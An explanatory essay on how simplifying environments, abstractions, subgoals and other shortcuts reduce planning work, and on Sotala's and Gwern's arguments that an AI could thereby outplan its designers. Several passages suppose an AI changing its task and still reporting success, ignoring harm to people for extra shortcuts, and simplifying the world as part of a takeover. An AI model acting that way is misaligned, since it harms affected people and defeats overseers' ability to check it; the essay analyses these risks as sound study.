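# Simplifying the environment as a route to superhuman planning

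## What does it mean to simplify an environment?

Planning is working out a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. A planner, which can be a person, a robot or a program, can get better results either by using more time or computing power to examine more possibilities, or by making its problem easier so that there are fewer to examine. Simplifying the environment makes the problem easier because the planner changes its surroundings so that it has less to predict. For example, people who hang their keys on the same hook every evening don't have to plan a search for them.

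In *Simplifying the environment*, the AI safety researcher Kaj Sotala proposed that AI systems with almost any goal would have a reason to simplify their environments. If so, an AI of roughly human ability might outplan the people who built it by making problems easier in ways they had missed, without thinking any harder than they do. Whether this is plausible depends on why planning takes so much work and what reduces that work.

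### Why planning is hard

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. The planner also needs a rule for predicting what each action does. *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025) formally defines a solution as a plan that ends in a goal state when its actions are carried out in order from the starting state.

In the *Forward Planning* section of Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, David Poole and Alan Mackworth use the example of a robot that delivers coffee and mail around an office. They describe a state as a full list of the facts that matter: where the robot is, whether it is holding coffee, whether it is holding mail, whether mail is waiting, and whether the customer still wants coffee. The state space is a graph of all such states, in which each action is a link from one state to another. A plan is a path from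 the starting state to the goal.

Two numbers govern how hard it is to find that path. The branching factor, b, is the number of actions available at each step, and the depth, d, is the number of steps to the goal. Poole and Mackworth's robot has an easy life, with three actions open to it at the start and never more than four. Suppose instead that a robot has to take a parcel from a loading dock to an office upstairs, that it has ten possible actions at every step (drive to one doorway or another, call the elevator, nudge a chair aside, wait), and that the job takes six steps. A blind search, meaning one with no hint about which actions look promising, examines about b^d sequences:

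10^6 = 1,000,000.

Each further step multiplies the work by ten, so a computer ten times as fast lets the robot look only one step further ahead. Poole and Mackworth show in their section on *Uninformed Search Strategies* that the time and memory needed for breadth-first search both grow exponentially with the length of the shortest solution.

Shrinking the problem greatly reduces the number of possible sequences. Halving the number of actions cuts the total from a million to 5^6 = 15,625, while halving the number of steps instead cuts it to 10^3 = 1,000. Halving the steps takes the square root of the total, and it saves more than halving the actions whenever the planner has more than four actions.

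The formula b^d overstates the work for any planner that doesn't search blindly. Many sequences of actions lead to the same situation, and a program that remembers where it has been need not explore that situation twice. The overestimate can be large. The fifteen-tile sliding puzzle has about 10 trillion reachable states (16!/2), and computer scientists do not expect to find a general method for such puzzles that does much better than search in the worst case. Yet the best programs find the shortest solution to a random fifteen-tile puzzle in a few milliseconds, according to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig in *Solving Problems by Searching*, a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*.

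So the size of a problem on paper is a poor guide to its difficulty in practice. A better measure is its effective complexity, the work a particular planner needs to solve it using the shortcuts available to that planner. This depends on the planner as well as the problem. One planner can need a thousand times less work than another with identical hardware to do the same task, if it has a shortcut that the other lacks.

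### Four kinds of shortcut

A shortcut is any step that sharply cuts effective complexity. It can change the planner's model, its method, the world or the task. The parcel robot can use all four kinds, and the made-up figures below illustrate roughly how much each might save.

The robot can simplify its model by leaving things out. It can ignore the color of the walls and treat "go to the elevator" as one action, although getting there involves several smaller ones. This coarser description is called an abstraction. If it turns six steps into three, the search drops to 1,000 sequences. Russell and Norvig argue for abstraction using the example of a traveler driving across Romania, who would never get out of the parking lot if every plan had to specify each one-degree turn of the steering wheel. They call an abstraction valid if the planner can expand any coarse plan into a detailed one that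 works, and useful if each coarse step is easy to carry out without further planning.

Real abstractions often fall short of validity. Nau's lectures describe a service robot that fetches an object from another room with a five-step plan. The plan leaves out how to grip a doorknob and open a door, and it can fail if the gripper slips, the door is locked, or somebody puts a different object on the robot. Nau considers such errors acceptable if they are infrequent and have no severe consequences. This rule is sensible for delivering parcels, but worrying for some other jobs.

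Improving the method means searching the same description more cleverly. The robot could search forward from the loading dock and backward from the office at the same time, and stop when the two searches meet. Each search then covers three steps, so the total is about 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 sequences, and the resulting plan is just as good. But Poole and Mackworth point out that a goal usually leaves most facts about the world unspecified, so a huge number of states may satisfy it, and searching backward from all of them can be impractical. A more common improvement is a heuristic, a quick estimate of how much work remains from a given state, such as the distance to the office. With a good heuristic, the robot never looks at most of the space.

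Simplifying an environment means changing the world so that a planner has less to search. Someone, perhaps the robot itself, clears the chairs and boxes out of the corridor and paints a line on the floor. Half of the ten actions existed only to deal with obstacles, so five remain and the search falls to 5^6 = 15,625 sequences. If following the line also replaces every two steps with one, the search falls to 5^3 = 125. Kristian Hammond and colleagues called one version of this "stabilization", in which an agent keeps part of the world fixed so that it doesn't have to reason about it.

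Last, the robot can change the task. It leaves the parcel at the reception desk, four steps away, and counts that as a delivery. It then has to search 10,000 sequences instead of a million.

These shortcuts differ in whom they affect. A better model or method changes nothing outside the planner. Harm may still follow, because the planner can now carry out a plan that it could not have found before, or because its model left out something that mattered, such as a person standing behind a door. But that harm comes from the plan, not the shortcut. Clearing the corridor affects people before the robot has delivered anything, because whoever used those chairs has lost them. Changing the task is harder to classify. The edit takes place inside the planner, but the person upstairs now has to come down to collect the parcel. Unless that person agreed to the change, the robot has shifted part of its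 work onto them, and it may still report success.

Changing the world and simplifying the model also work together. Standard planning methods assume that only one agent acts, that nothing changes unless the agent changes it, and that each action has exactly one result. Nau notes that most real environments break these assumptions. A robot that assumes a corridor is empty will sometimes hit a chair, but if it clears the corridor first, the assumption becomes true. Changing the world is appealing largely because it makes a simple model safe to use.

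### How people simplify a maze

Simplifying the model is the shortcut for which psychologists have direct evidence in people. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) analyzed data from 161 people who steered a blue dot through twelve mazes on a screen. Each maze was an 11-by-11 grid with cross-shaped walls in the middle, a goal, and seven blue obstacles whose positions changed from maze to maze. Participants could see the whole maze, so the only question was which obstacles they would take into account. After each maze, the researchers highlighted the obstacles one by one and asked participants to rate, on an eight-point scale, how aware of each they had been.

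Ho and colleagues compared the answers with a formula for the ideal simplification. Let c be a simplified picture of the maze that contains only some of the obstacles. Its value is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c),

where π_c is the best plan according to the simplified picture, U(π_c) is how well that plan does in the real maze, and C(c) is the number of obstacles in the picture. Since every move in the maze costs one point and every obstacle in the picture also costs one point, an obstacle earns its place roughly when knowing about it saves more than one move. Seven obstacles allow 2^7 = 128 different pictures. Ho and colleagues computed the value of each and derived from these values the probability that a person would include any given obstacle.

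As predicted, people tended to report noticing those of the 84 obstacles that the formula rated more likely than not to be included. The formula also predicted what people later recalled in a harder test, which used obstacles that were far from the best route but still affected which route was best. The researchers ran two control groups to rule out that looking at a maze or moving through it had produced the pattern. One group saw the same layouts while doing an unrelated task, and the other followed a trail of crumbs along a route that somebody else had planned. The formula still explained part of the planners' memory that the controls' memory could not.

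This is good evidence that people plan over reduced pictures, but weaker evidence that they find the best ones, since Ho and colleagues deliberately left open how anyone would do so. To score all 128 pictures, they had to solve 128 planning problems, which would defeat the purpose for someone trying to save effort on one. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) address this difficulty in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*. In their model, the planner starts with an almost empty picture, imagines moving toward the goal, and adds an obstacle only when the imagined path is about to run into it. The planner also drops obstacles that have not mattered for a while.

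Chen and colleagues reanalyzed the data from all nine of Ho's planning experiments. The clearest results came from two in which people had to hover over hidden obstacles with a mouse to reveal them. The just-in-time model's predictions correlated with people's behavior at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the ideal simplification. In a memory experiment the two were nearly equal, at 0.95 and 0.93. The just-in-time model also represented fewer obstacles on average. It seems that a planner can get most of the benefit of simplifying without searching for the best simplification, as long as a decent route is good enough.

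People's pictures also contain errors that a sensible designer would leave out. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, He et al., 2026) reanalyzes two of Ho's data sets and reports a new experiment. People tended to include irrelevant obstacles in their pictures when these were close to relevant ones. They came closer to the ideal when the relevant obstacles all lay on one side of the maze, where a single spotlight of attention could cover them. A program need not share this weakness. It is unclear how much it would gain by avoiding it, because these mazes are small and have nothing hidden, unlike most planning problems that matter.

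### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The arithmetic and the maze experiments make it fairly safe to believe that simplification helps planners, as long as the shortcut takes less effort than it saves. The claim that an AI would seek simplification unprompted needs its own evidence, and so does the claim that simplification would make the AI superhuman, meaning a better planner than any person.

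The claim about seeking rests on the idea of convergent instrumental goals, which are subgoals, such as acquiring resources, that are useful for almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these subgoals because they help in so many situations.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to Bostrom's inference that an agent will pursue something because it would help the agent reach its goals. Agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the rest to one. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Even when agents do pursue such things, they may go only so far. Most people want some money, but very few want to rule the world. Thorstad is writing about power, but the same objection applies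 to simplifying an environment. An empty corridor would help the parcel robot, but the robot may leave the chairs alone because its makers trained it to respect other people's property, or it may move only one chair.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea of convergence and finds at least some truth in it. But he argues that one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing the agent's final goals, which limits what the idea can predict. Simplicity has the same problem, or perhaps a worse one. A bare corridor is simple for a robot that delivers parcels, but useless to one that has to find seats for visitors.

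Superhuman planning means planning better than people do, so a shortcut that everyone can use doesn't help an AI achieve it. A clear corridor, for example, lets human couriers walk faster too. To pull ahead, an AI would have to find shortcuts that people had overlooked, or use known ones with fewer resources or more ruthlessly than people do. The AI wouldn't have to seek simplification of its own accord, since engineers could simplify the environment for it.

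## What is the argument that this could carry an AI past its designers?

The argument is a response to a common objection to the idea of superhuman AI, which is that the world is too complex to predict, so extra intelligence soon stops helping. On this view, an AI twice as clever as its designers could predict only a little further ahead than they can, and would gain little from doing so.

### Why more intelligence might not help

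Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, objects that errors accumulate the further ahead anyone tries to look, until things become "too misty to compute any more" (quoted in Sotala, 2016, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*). Beyond that distance, he argues, more computing power doesn't help, and reducing the errors in the model takes exponentially more computation. He concludes that there is probably a limit to how intelligent anything can be, much as there is a limit to how precisely a machine tool can cut.

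Sotala illustrates the point with weather forecasting. Forecasters have few measurements compared with everything in the atmosphere that can vary, and small errors in those measurements grow. If the error doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions twice as precisely extends the useful forecast by two days, and measuring them a thousand times as precisely extends it by only about twenty.

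Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer, makes a similar objection in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, which argues against the idea that an AI could improve itself to godlike intelligence almost overnight. He holds that the computation needed to solve most interesting problems grows much faster than the problems do. Chemists have used computers since the 1950s, and a dollar now buys trillions of times as much computing power, yet exact calculations are still hopeless for systems of more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximations, which are also the least accurate, take work proportional to N^2 for a system of size N.

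Naam then applies the N^2 rule to designing intelligence. Suppose that an AI is twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. It can design a successor about 1.41 times (√2) as intelligent as itself, and that successor can add only a further factor of about 1.19. The total gain approaches

2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2,

so the improvement stops at one doubling. The rule is only an analogy, and Naam gives no evidence that designing intelligence follows it.

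Both objections assume that the difficulty of the problem is fixed, but a planner can often change the thing it is trying to predict. The assumption is reasonable for a weather forecaster, who can't calm the atmosphere to make tomorrow's weather easier to predict.

### Simplification as an instrumental goal

In *Simplifying the environment* (2016), Sotala starts from the same difficulty as Lawrence, which is that an environment becomes harder to predict as more of its parts interact. Go is harder than chess because players have more moves to choose from and a single stone can change the game in ways that are hard to foresee.

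Because simplifying the environment saves computing power, Sotala regards it as part of either cognitive enhancement (becoming better at thinking) or resource acquisition, two more familiar instrumental goals. He doesn't say which, and it matters little, because halving the computation a plan needs is about as good as doubling the speed of the computer that makes it, except that the saving applies only in the simplified environment.

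In one of Sotala's examples, programmers hide the details of one layer of software from the next so that they have less to keep track of. In another, people construct buildings with steady indoor climates. Human bodies also keep their internal conditions steady, which arguably gave evolution a smaller space to search for useful features. Sotala also lists insurance, which people sometimes buy knowing that it will cost them more than it pays out on average, and the common preference for leaving things as they are.

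A commenter on the post objected that risk aversion alone explains the last two. People lose more from a large loss than they gain from an equally large windfall, so insurance can be worth buying even at a bad price. Suppose someone has $100,000, faces a 1% chance of losing $90,000, and values each doubling of wealth equally. Their expected loss is $900, but they would benefit from paying up to about $2,280 to remove the risk. The commenter added that habits and conventions just cut overheads, so the whole drive might belong under a general drive for efficiency. Sotala accepted these as good points. He also conceded that he had no citable source for another example, the Go program AlphaGo giving up points to keep its games simple.

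The reader was right about insurance. A planner with unlimited computing power would still have a reason to insure itself, because a large loss would still harm it, but it would have no reason to simplify anything just to save thought. Software layers therefore support Sotala's idea in a way that insurance does not. Other readers did not challenge him much further. When Sotala shared the post on the forum LessWrong, it drew few replies, one of which compared it to the Serenity Prayer.

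Sotala allows for exceptions, mainly when an agent has an opponent. Go players who are losing sometimes complicate the position in the hope of a lucky break. He also doubts that the idea extends to a whole world. An AI that wanted to take over might like the world to be simpler, but he can't say how it would do this. Human research has made parts of the present world fairly well understood, and an AI that destroyed them could be left in a world that nobody had studied. People often simplify their surroundings by building something, such as a house, rather than tearing things down.

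He adds that the world may already be too complicated for any takeover plan to work reliably, even for a superintelligence. People might use complexity as a defense by making their own reactions so hard to model that an AI would have to remove the complication first, and so reveal itself. Sotala's post is therefore a claim about what AIs would want. He doesn't argue that simplification would make them better planners than people, and some of what he says suggests it might not.

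### Doing without a master plan

In the 2017 version of *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala grants that no AI could make a single plan that allows for every possibility, but argues that it wouldn't need one. Experts at most games can't work out a winning strategy from the first move. They win by responding to each new position better than a novice does, and an AI could beat its human adversaries in the same way if it adapted faster than they did.

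This helps because it reduces the number of sequences to search. The parcel robot from the previous section faced 10^6 sequences because it planned all six steps at once. If it can look around and plan again after every two steps, it searches 10^2 = 100 sequences three times, or 300 in all. For this to work, it needs some way to judge which positions are promising after two steps, and it must not make an early mistake that it can't undo.

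Sotala also argues that people are probably not close to the limits of prediction. Part of his evidence is a forecasting contest that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run, in which the best participants were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Some of them spent only a few hours a day on it, so they probably didn't win by considering vastly more factors. This is good evidence that skill can push Lawrence's mist further back, though not remove it. Sotala's earlier draft also quotes Tetlock's finding that experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts, which supports Lawrence.

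In that draft, Sotala also called it plausible that AI systems could become dominant within days or weeks, a claim that is not in the 2017 version. Both versions set aside the important question of what narrower AI systems people would already have by then to detect and respond to a more general one.

### Ways around a hard problem

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, answers Naam's side of the objection. Gwern first sets it out as a numbered argument, with five premises that amount to this:

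1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve belong to difficult classes, such as the NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a method that stays fast in the worst case.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals can.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

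Three further steps lead to the conclusion that AIs, even all of them together, will change little. Gwern thinks the conclusion follows from the five premises, but that each premise is doubtful or false.

The main problem with the first premise is that proofs of difficulty usually concern a general method that finds the exact best answer even in the worst case, which agents rarely need. Gwern lists seven ways around a hard problem, in roughly increasing order of practical importance. The proof may not apply, or may depend on a conjecture that turns out to be false. A method that uses random choices may be faster, at a small risk of error. Typical cases may be far easier than the worst one, as with the fifteen-tile puzzle. A program can specialize in the kind of input it gets, or accept an answer that is nearly the best. For example, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities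 is a standard hard problem, but by 2007 researchers had a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.

The sixth way is for the planner, or somebody acting for it, to change the problem by redefining the task or altering the surroundings so that the difficulty no longer arises and the strengths of computers count for more. Gwern says people overlook this because of functional fixity, the habit of seeing a thing only in its usual role. A self-driving car may see less well than a human driver, but engineers can fit it with LIDAR, a laser sensor that would only distract a person. A warehouse robot may navigate less well than a human worker, but with white lines or barcode tags on the floor it can always determine its location. In support, Gwern cites a saying attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, about controlling whatever one cannot predict, and a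 remark by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that we can know the past but not control it, and control the future but not know it.

These examples show that a machine of modest ability can do very well once somebody has changed its problem. But in both cases people made the change. Engineers came up with the barcodes for the warehouse robot, and the robot has not outplanned those engineers.

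Gwern's seventh way is to solve problems that people can't or won't attempt, such as working out a photograph's location from the image alone.

Gwern uses chess to argue against the premise that a slight edge brings only slight rewards. In 2016 the program Komodo was rated 3358, while Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was about 2882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game against him. Ignoring draws, that means Komodo would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

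Some of Gwern's criticism of Naam no longer applies. It concerns an earlier version of Naam's calculation, in which an AI could design only a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself instead, which is true, but Naam's current figures avoid the problem. Gwern's objection that the calculation gives every generation the same amount of computing power still holds, because an AI might get more.

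Gwern says that any one of these replies is enough to refute the complexity objection. This seems right, because the objection needs every one of its premises. But refuting an argument that AI must be weak doesn't show that it will be strong. Gwern concludes only that we can learn little from complexity theory about what either people or AIs can do, and that anyone who wants to set a limit needs a much more detailed analysis.

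### The argument in full

Sotala supplies a reason for an AI to simplify its problems, and Gwern a reason to think that this can pay off. Together with the idea of effective complexity, their points suggest the following argument:

1. How much work a planner needs depends on the shortcuts available to it as well as on the problem. (Conceptual)
2. Many problems that matter have large shortcuts that people don't yet use. (Empirical)
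3. An AI of roughly human ability could find or create some of these shortcuts with less effort than they save. (Empirical)
4. The AI would do so, either because simpler problems help with almost any goal or because somebody told it to. (Partly conceptual, but how real systems behave is an empirical matter)
5. Its designers would not use the same shortcuts as soon or as well. (Empirical)
6. Opponents, missing information and costs would not cancel the gain. (Empirical)

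Therefore, the AI would plan better than its designers on these problems, although it is no better than they are at thinking.

Only the first premise is safe without further evidence. Someone who gave each of the other five an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would give all five together a chance of about 33%. Hertling's reply to Naam, *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears* (2014), compares the whole debate to Drake's equation, which estimates the number of alien civilizations by multiplying quantities that nobody knows precisely. The 80% figures here are also guesses, so the 33% shows only how quickly the combined probability falls when several premises are uncertain.

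Neither Sotala nor Gwern offers much support for the claim that designers would fall behind. Designers can copy what their AI does, and they can run it as a tool and keep the results. Naam points out that they are also more numerous than they seem. Counting everyone who contributed to the hardware, including the advances in metallurgy and in printing circuits onto chips, an AI's makers number in the tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands. An AI slightly smarter than one person would not come close to matching all of them.

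### What would give the AI the lead?

Faster thinking might carry an AI past its designers by letting it find a shortcut first and use it before anyone caught up. Sotala notes that AlphaGo trained for perhaps a year in total before it beat Lee Sedol, who had played Go professionally since 1995. But the lead would last only until the designers copied the shortcut. Speed also helps least with changes to the physical world, because thinking faster doesn't reduce the time needed to move chairs out of a corridor. And a much faster AI would outplan its designers even without shortcuts, so relying on speed gives up the most interesting part of the argument, which is that an AI could pull ahead without thinking harder.

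Scale is more promising, because it explains why good shortcuts might go unused. A shortcut that takes C hours to create and saves s hours per use recovers that time only after C/s uses. If working out a better way to plan deliveries takes 1,000 hours and saves one minute per delivery, it takes 60,000 deliveries to recover the time. A courier who makes 20 a day would need 3,000 working days, so the effort wouldn't be worthwhile. A thousand robots that work at the same rate and share what they learn would need three days. Software is also easy to copy. Gwern contrasts a champion Go player, who needs more than fifteen years of training, with the program AlphaZero, which anyone who has it can copy to another computer. But a delivery company can do this calculation as easily as its robots can. Scale gives an advantage to whoever controls the fleet, normally the designers or their customers.

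An AI's lead over its designers would last longer if they could not follow its shortcut at all. Sotala cites research finding that people's mental simulations tend to involve about three causes and six steps. Computer models can handle thousands of variables, so an AI might describe a problem in terms that make it easy for the AI but mean nothing to a person. Go is a partial example. Professionals who watched AlphaGo found some of its moves novel, and Gwern reports that by 2018 a human partner no longer improved the best programs' play.

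Even then, designers who can't understand a shortcut can ask the AI to use it for them. They get the better plan but lose much of their ability to check it, and they stay ahead only as long as the AI is really working for them. It is also unclear how often such shortcuts exist outside games and other tasks with plenty of data and clear feedback.

Designers may also understand a shortcut and refuse to use it. The parcel robot's makers, for instance, may leave the chairs in the corridor because people sit on them. An AI that gave no weight to those people would have more shortcuts available than its makers do, and the makers would not close the gap by copying it, because they don't want to use those shortcuts. Of the four answers, this one requires the least intelligence from the AI, but it depends more on the AI's circumstances. Ruthless people already have these options, and others often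 stop them because the side effects are easy to see. An AI would gain a lasting lead this way only if the people it harmed failed to notice, or could not stop it when they did.

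## How much can hidden structure shrink a planning problem?

An AI can gain a lot from shortcuts only if important planning problems are much easier than they look. Complexity theory, the study of how the work of solving a problem grows with its size, suggests that no method can solve every planning problem quickly. But many of the problems people give to planning programs are far easier than the worst case, and researchers have found ways to measure how much easier.

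### The worst case

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied one of the simplest forms of planning, in which nothing happens by chance and each fact is either true or false. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the planner can use it, and postconditions, the facts it changes. For example, the parcel robot must be standing next to the elevator to call it, and afterward the elevator door is open.

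Bylander proved that deciding whether such a problem has any solution is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem (like n^2 or n^3, but not 2^n). The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve all of them in polynomial time, though nobody has proved it.

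Bylander's proof has two parts. The first shows that planning needs only modest memory, using a method that repeatedly cuts the plan in half. Suppose a program has to find out whether a plan of at most 1,024 steps exists. It tries every state as the halfway point and checks whether it can reach that state within 512 steps and then the goal within another 512. It splits each half in the same way until it is down to single steps. This takes only ten rounds of halving, and the program stores only a few states per round, so it needs little memory, although it may run for an extremely long time.

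Bylander shows that planning is as hard as any other problem in PSPACE by turning any computation with limited memory into a planning problem. Some facts record which symbol is in each memory cell, and others record what the machine will do next. The actions are the machine's steps, and the goal is for the machine to accept its input. A fast method for all planning problems would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

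Limiting what actions can do helps surprisingly little. Planning is still PSPACE-complete when every action has just two preconditions and two postconditions, or when every action changes just one fact. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) studies actions with one precondition and one postcondition, a case whose complexity is not fully settled.

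A few restrictions do make planning easy. If actions only make facts true, the shortest plan has at most as many steps as there are facts. Finding it can still be hard, because making one fact true may block an action that needs it to be false. But if no action needs a fact to be false, the planner can take every available action until no new facts become true. Planning is also easy if actions have no preconditions. Real tasks seldom meet these conditions in full, but people can bring a task closer to them. Propping a door open, for example, removes a precondition from every plan that goes through it.

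### Good plans can be easy when the best one is hard

Part of the difficulty disappears if the plan doesn't have to be the shortest. In the blocks world, a classic test problem, blocks stand in stacks on a table and the planner has to rearrange them into a different set of stacks. It can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, proved that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. But finding a plan of any length is easy, because the planner can put every block on the table and then build the new stacks from the bottom up. With m blocks, this takes at most 2m moves.

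That plan can waste many moves. If 99 blocks out of 100 are already stacked correctly and the last one belongs on top, the plan takes nearly 200 moves when one would be enough. Gupta and Nau give a better method, which leaves a block alone if it and everything under it are already in place. It moves other blocks straight to their final positions where it can, and puts a block on the table only when it has to. If q of the m blocks start in the right place, every plan needs at least m − q moves, because each of the other blocks has to move at least once. Gupta and Nau's method never needs more than 2(m − q) moves, so its plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one.

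Situations called deadlocks make the shortest plan hard to find. Suppose block A sits on C and has to end up on E, while D sits on E and has to end up on C. Neither can go to its final place first, so one of them must wait on the table. Moving one block to the table sometimes breaks several deadlocks at once, and the hard part is choosing the fewest such moves that break them all. Finding the shortest plan saves at most half the moves, which matters much more to a shipping company than to someone tidying up toys.

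The method also depends on having plenty of room on the table. Gupta and Nau show that if table space is limited, and blocks differ in size and can't rest on smaller ones, even the shortest plan may be exponentially long. The Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a pile of discs between three pegs, is an example. Ten discs take 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 moves, and twenty take more than a million.

Programs can sometimes solve even large NP-hard problems exactly. Gwern notes that they have found the shortest round trip through as many as 85,900 cities.

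### Dividing a problem into subgoals

Much bigger savings come from splitting a long plan into short ones. If ten actions are available at each step and the goal is twelve steps away, blind search faces 10^12 sequences. Suppose instead that the planner knows three subgoals, each four steps from the last, and the third is the goal itself. It then has three searches of 10^4 sequences:

3 × 10^4 = 30,000.

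This is about 33 million times fewer. The saving also grows with the length of the plan. Planning 120 steps would mean checking 10^120 sequences without subgoals, but 30 × 10^4 = 300,000 with a subgoal every four steps. With subgoals, the work grows in proportion to the length of the plan instead of exponentially.

The subgoals need to be fairly evenly spaced. If they come after two, five and twelve steps, the last search alone covers seven steps and has to check ten million sequences. The planner also has to know what the subgoals are, although it can guess up to a point. If it has to try a thousand sets of three to find one that works, it searches about 30 million sequences, which is still far below 10^12.

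It is harder to ensure that the planner can reach the subgoals in order without undoing any of them. Sussman's anomaly, a small blocks-world problem, shows what can go wrong. Block C sits on A, B stands alone, and the planner has to get A onto B and B onto C. If it starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then it has to take A off again to move B. If it starts with "B on C" and takes the most direct route, it puts B on C while C is still on A, which leaves A at the bottom of the pile. The planner must put C on the table first, which is not part of either subgoal.

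Subgoals are called serializable if a planner can achieve them one after another without undoing earlier ones. In 1987, the computer scientist Richard Korf analyzed how this property and others affect how much search a planner needs. Some problems lack serializable subgoals. For example, all the usual ways of solving a Rubik's Cube disturb finished parts and then restore them.

### Planning from coarse to fine

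The savings depend on good subgoals, which a planner can get by solving an abstract version of the problem that leaves out some details. It uses the situation after each step of the abstract plan as a subgoal at the next level of detail, and repeats this until no details are left out. The set of versions, ordered by level of detail, is called an abstraction hierarchy.

Knoblock (1991), in *Search reduction in hierarchical problem solving*, showed that a hierarchy can reduce the search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution, which matches the calculation with evenly spaced subgoals. This holds only under certain assumptions, one of which is that the planner can always fill in the details of a coarse plan without going back to choose another.

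The Tower of Hanoi suits this approach. The planner can ignore every disc but the largest and move that one to its peg, then add the next largest and work out where it has to go, and so on. Knoblock's program ALPINE generates such hierarchies automatically from a problem's description. In Knoblock (1993), *Empirical results*, planning with them cut the search on this puzzle from exponential to linear in the length of the plan. The plan itself is still long, because twenty discs take more than a million moves whatever hierarchy the planner uses.

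The saving also depends on how the planner searched before. According to *Abstracting the tower of hanoi*, abstraction saves an exponential amount of work compared with breadth-first search, which explores the whole space. A planner whose heuristic already lets it skip most of the space gains much less. Multiplying the savings from different shortcuts would therefore be a mistake, because the shortcuts often remove the same work.

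*Friends or Foes* is more pessimistic about abstraction. In its experiments, even handmade abstractions tended not to speed up planning programs unless the task contained huge amounts of irrelevant detail. This exception is serious because most real tasks contain that much. An office, for example, has thousands of objects that have nothing to do with delivering a parcel. Researchers leave out nearly all of them when they turn the delivery into a test problem, so a person has done much of the abstraction before the program starts. The finding is therefore strong evidence that abstraction adds little to a problem someone has already simplified, but much weaker evidence about a machine that has to simplify the problem itself.

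### When a shortcut costs more than it saves

A badly chosen hierarchy can make planning much less efficient. Bäckström and Jonsson (1995) proved this in *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, using a puzzle that amounts to a row of switches arranged in pairs. Every switch is off at the start, and the goal is to have both switches in the last pair on. The planner can change the switches in the first pair freely. In every later pair, it can change one switch only when both switches in the pair before are on, and the other only when both are off.

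The sensible approach to the last pair is to start with the switch that needs the previous pair off, because that pair is off already. The planner then turns the previous pair on, in the same manner, and finishes with the other switch. With n switches this takes n steps. But a hierarchy can force the planner to deal with the two switches in the opposite order. It then has to turn the previous pair on, flip one switch, turn the previous pair off again, and flip the other. Each of these detours contains further detours, so the plan grows to

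2^(n/2 + 1) − 2

steps. With 40 switches, the good hierarchy leads to a plan of 40 steps and the bad one to a plan of 2,097,150.

Neither hierarchy has an obvious flaw, since both let a planner always fill in its coarse plan without backtracking, and ALPINE could produce either one. Bäckström and Jonsson also proved that it is NP-hard to choose, from the hierarchies ALPINE could produce, one that allows the shortest plan. They add that an ordinary planner with a standard heuristic solves the switch puzzle quickly, so the difficulty here came entirely from the hierarchy.

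Stored sequences of actions, called macros, have a similar problem. A planner that often drives to the elevator, calls it and gets in could save these steps as a single action. Macros make plans shorter, but each one adds an option to consider at every step. The figures below are for the earlier problem with ten actions and twelve steps, where each macro replaces four steps and the planner can use every macro in every state.

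| Macros stored | How many times the plan uses one | Sequences to search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10^12 |
| 1 | 1 | 11^9 ≈ 2.4 billion |
| 20 | 3 | 30^3 = 27,000 |
| 20 | 1 | 30^9 ≈ 2 × 10^13 |
| 20 | 0 | 30^12 ≈ 5 × 10^17 |

A planner with twenty macros does very well if they cover the whole plan. If only one of them is useful, and only once, the planner does better with no macros. The limit in this case is eleven macros, because with twelve the extra options outweigh the three steps saved.

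Steven Minton found in 1985 that a program that saved every possible macro from its successful solutions became worse at planning. Jacky Baltes and Bruce MacDonald report this in Lowry's *Proceedings of the Workshop on Change of Representation and Problem Reformulation* (1992). They propose that a planner track how often each macro helps and delete the ones that don't help often enough. The planner has to try some bad macros to find the good ones, because it can't determine in advance which will help.

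These results limit the argument for superhuman planning but don't refute it. A planner that keeps every shortcut it finds may do worse than one with none, so an AI would need good judgment about which to keep. It could also test several shortcuts on small problems first, since a difference as large as 40 steps versus two million is easy to detect.

### Width: how many facts matter at once

Hierarchies and macros use a problem's structure. To measure how much structure typical problems contain, Lipovetzky and Geffner (2012) proposed width in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*. Width is roughly the number of facts a planner has to keep track of together to make progress.

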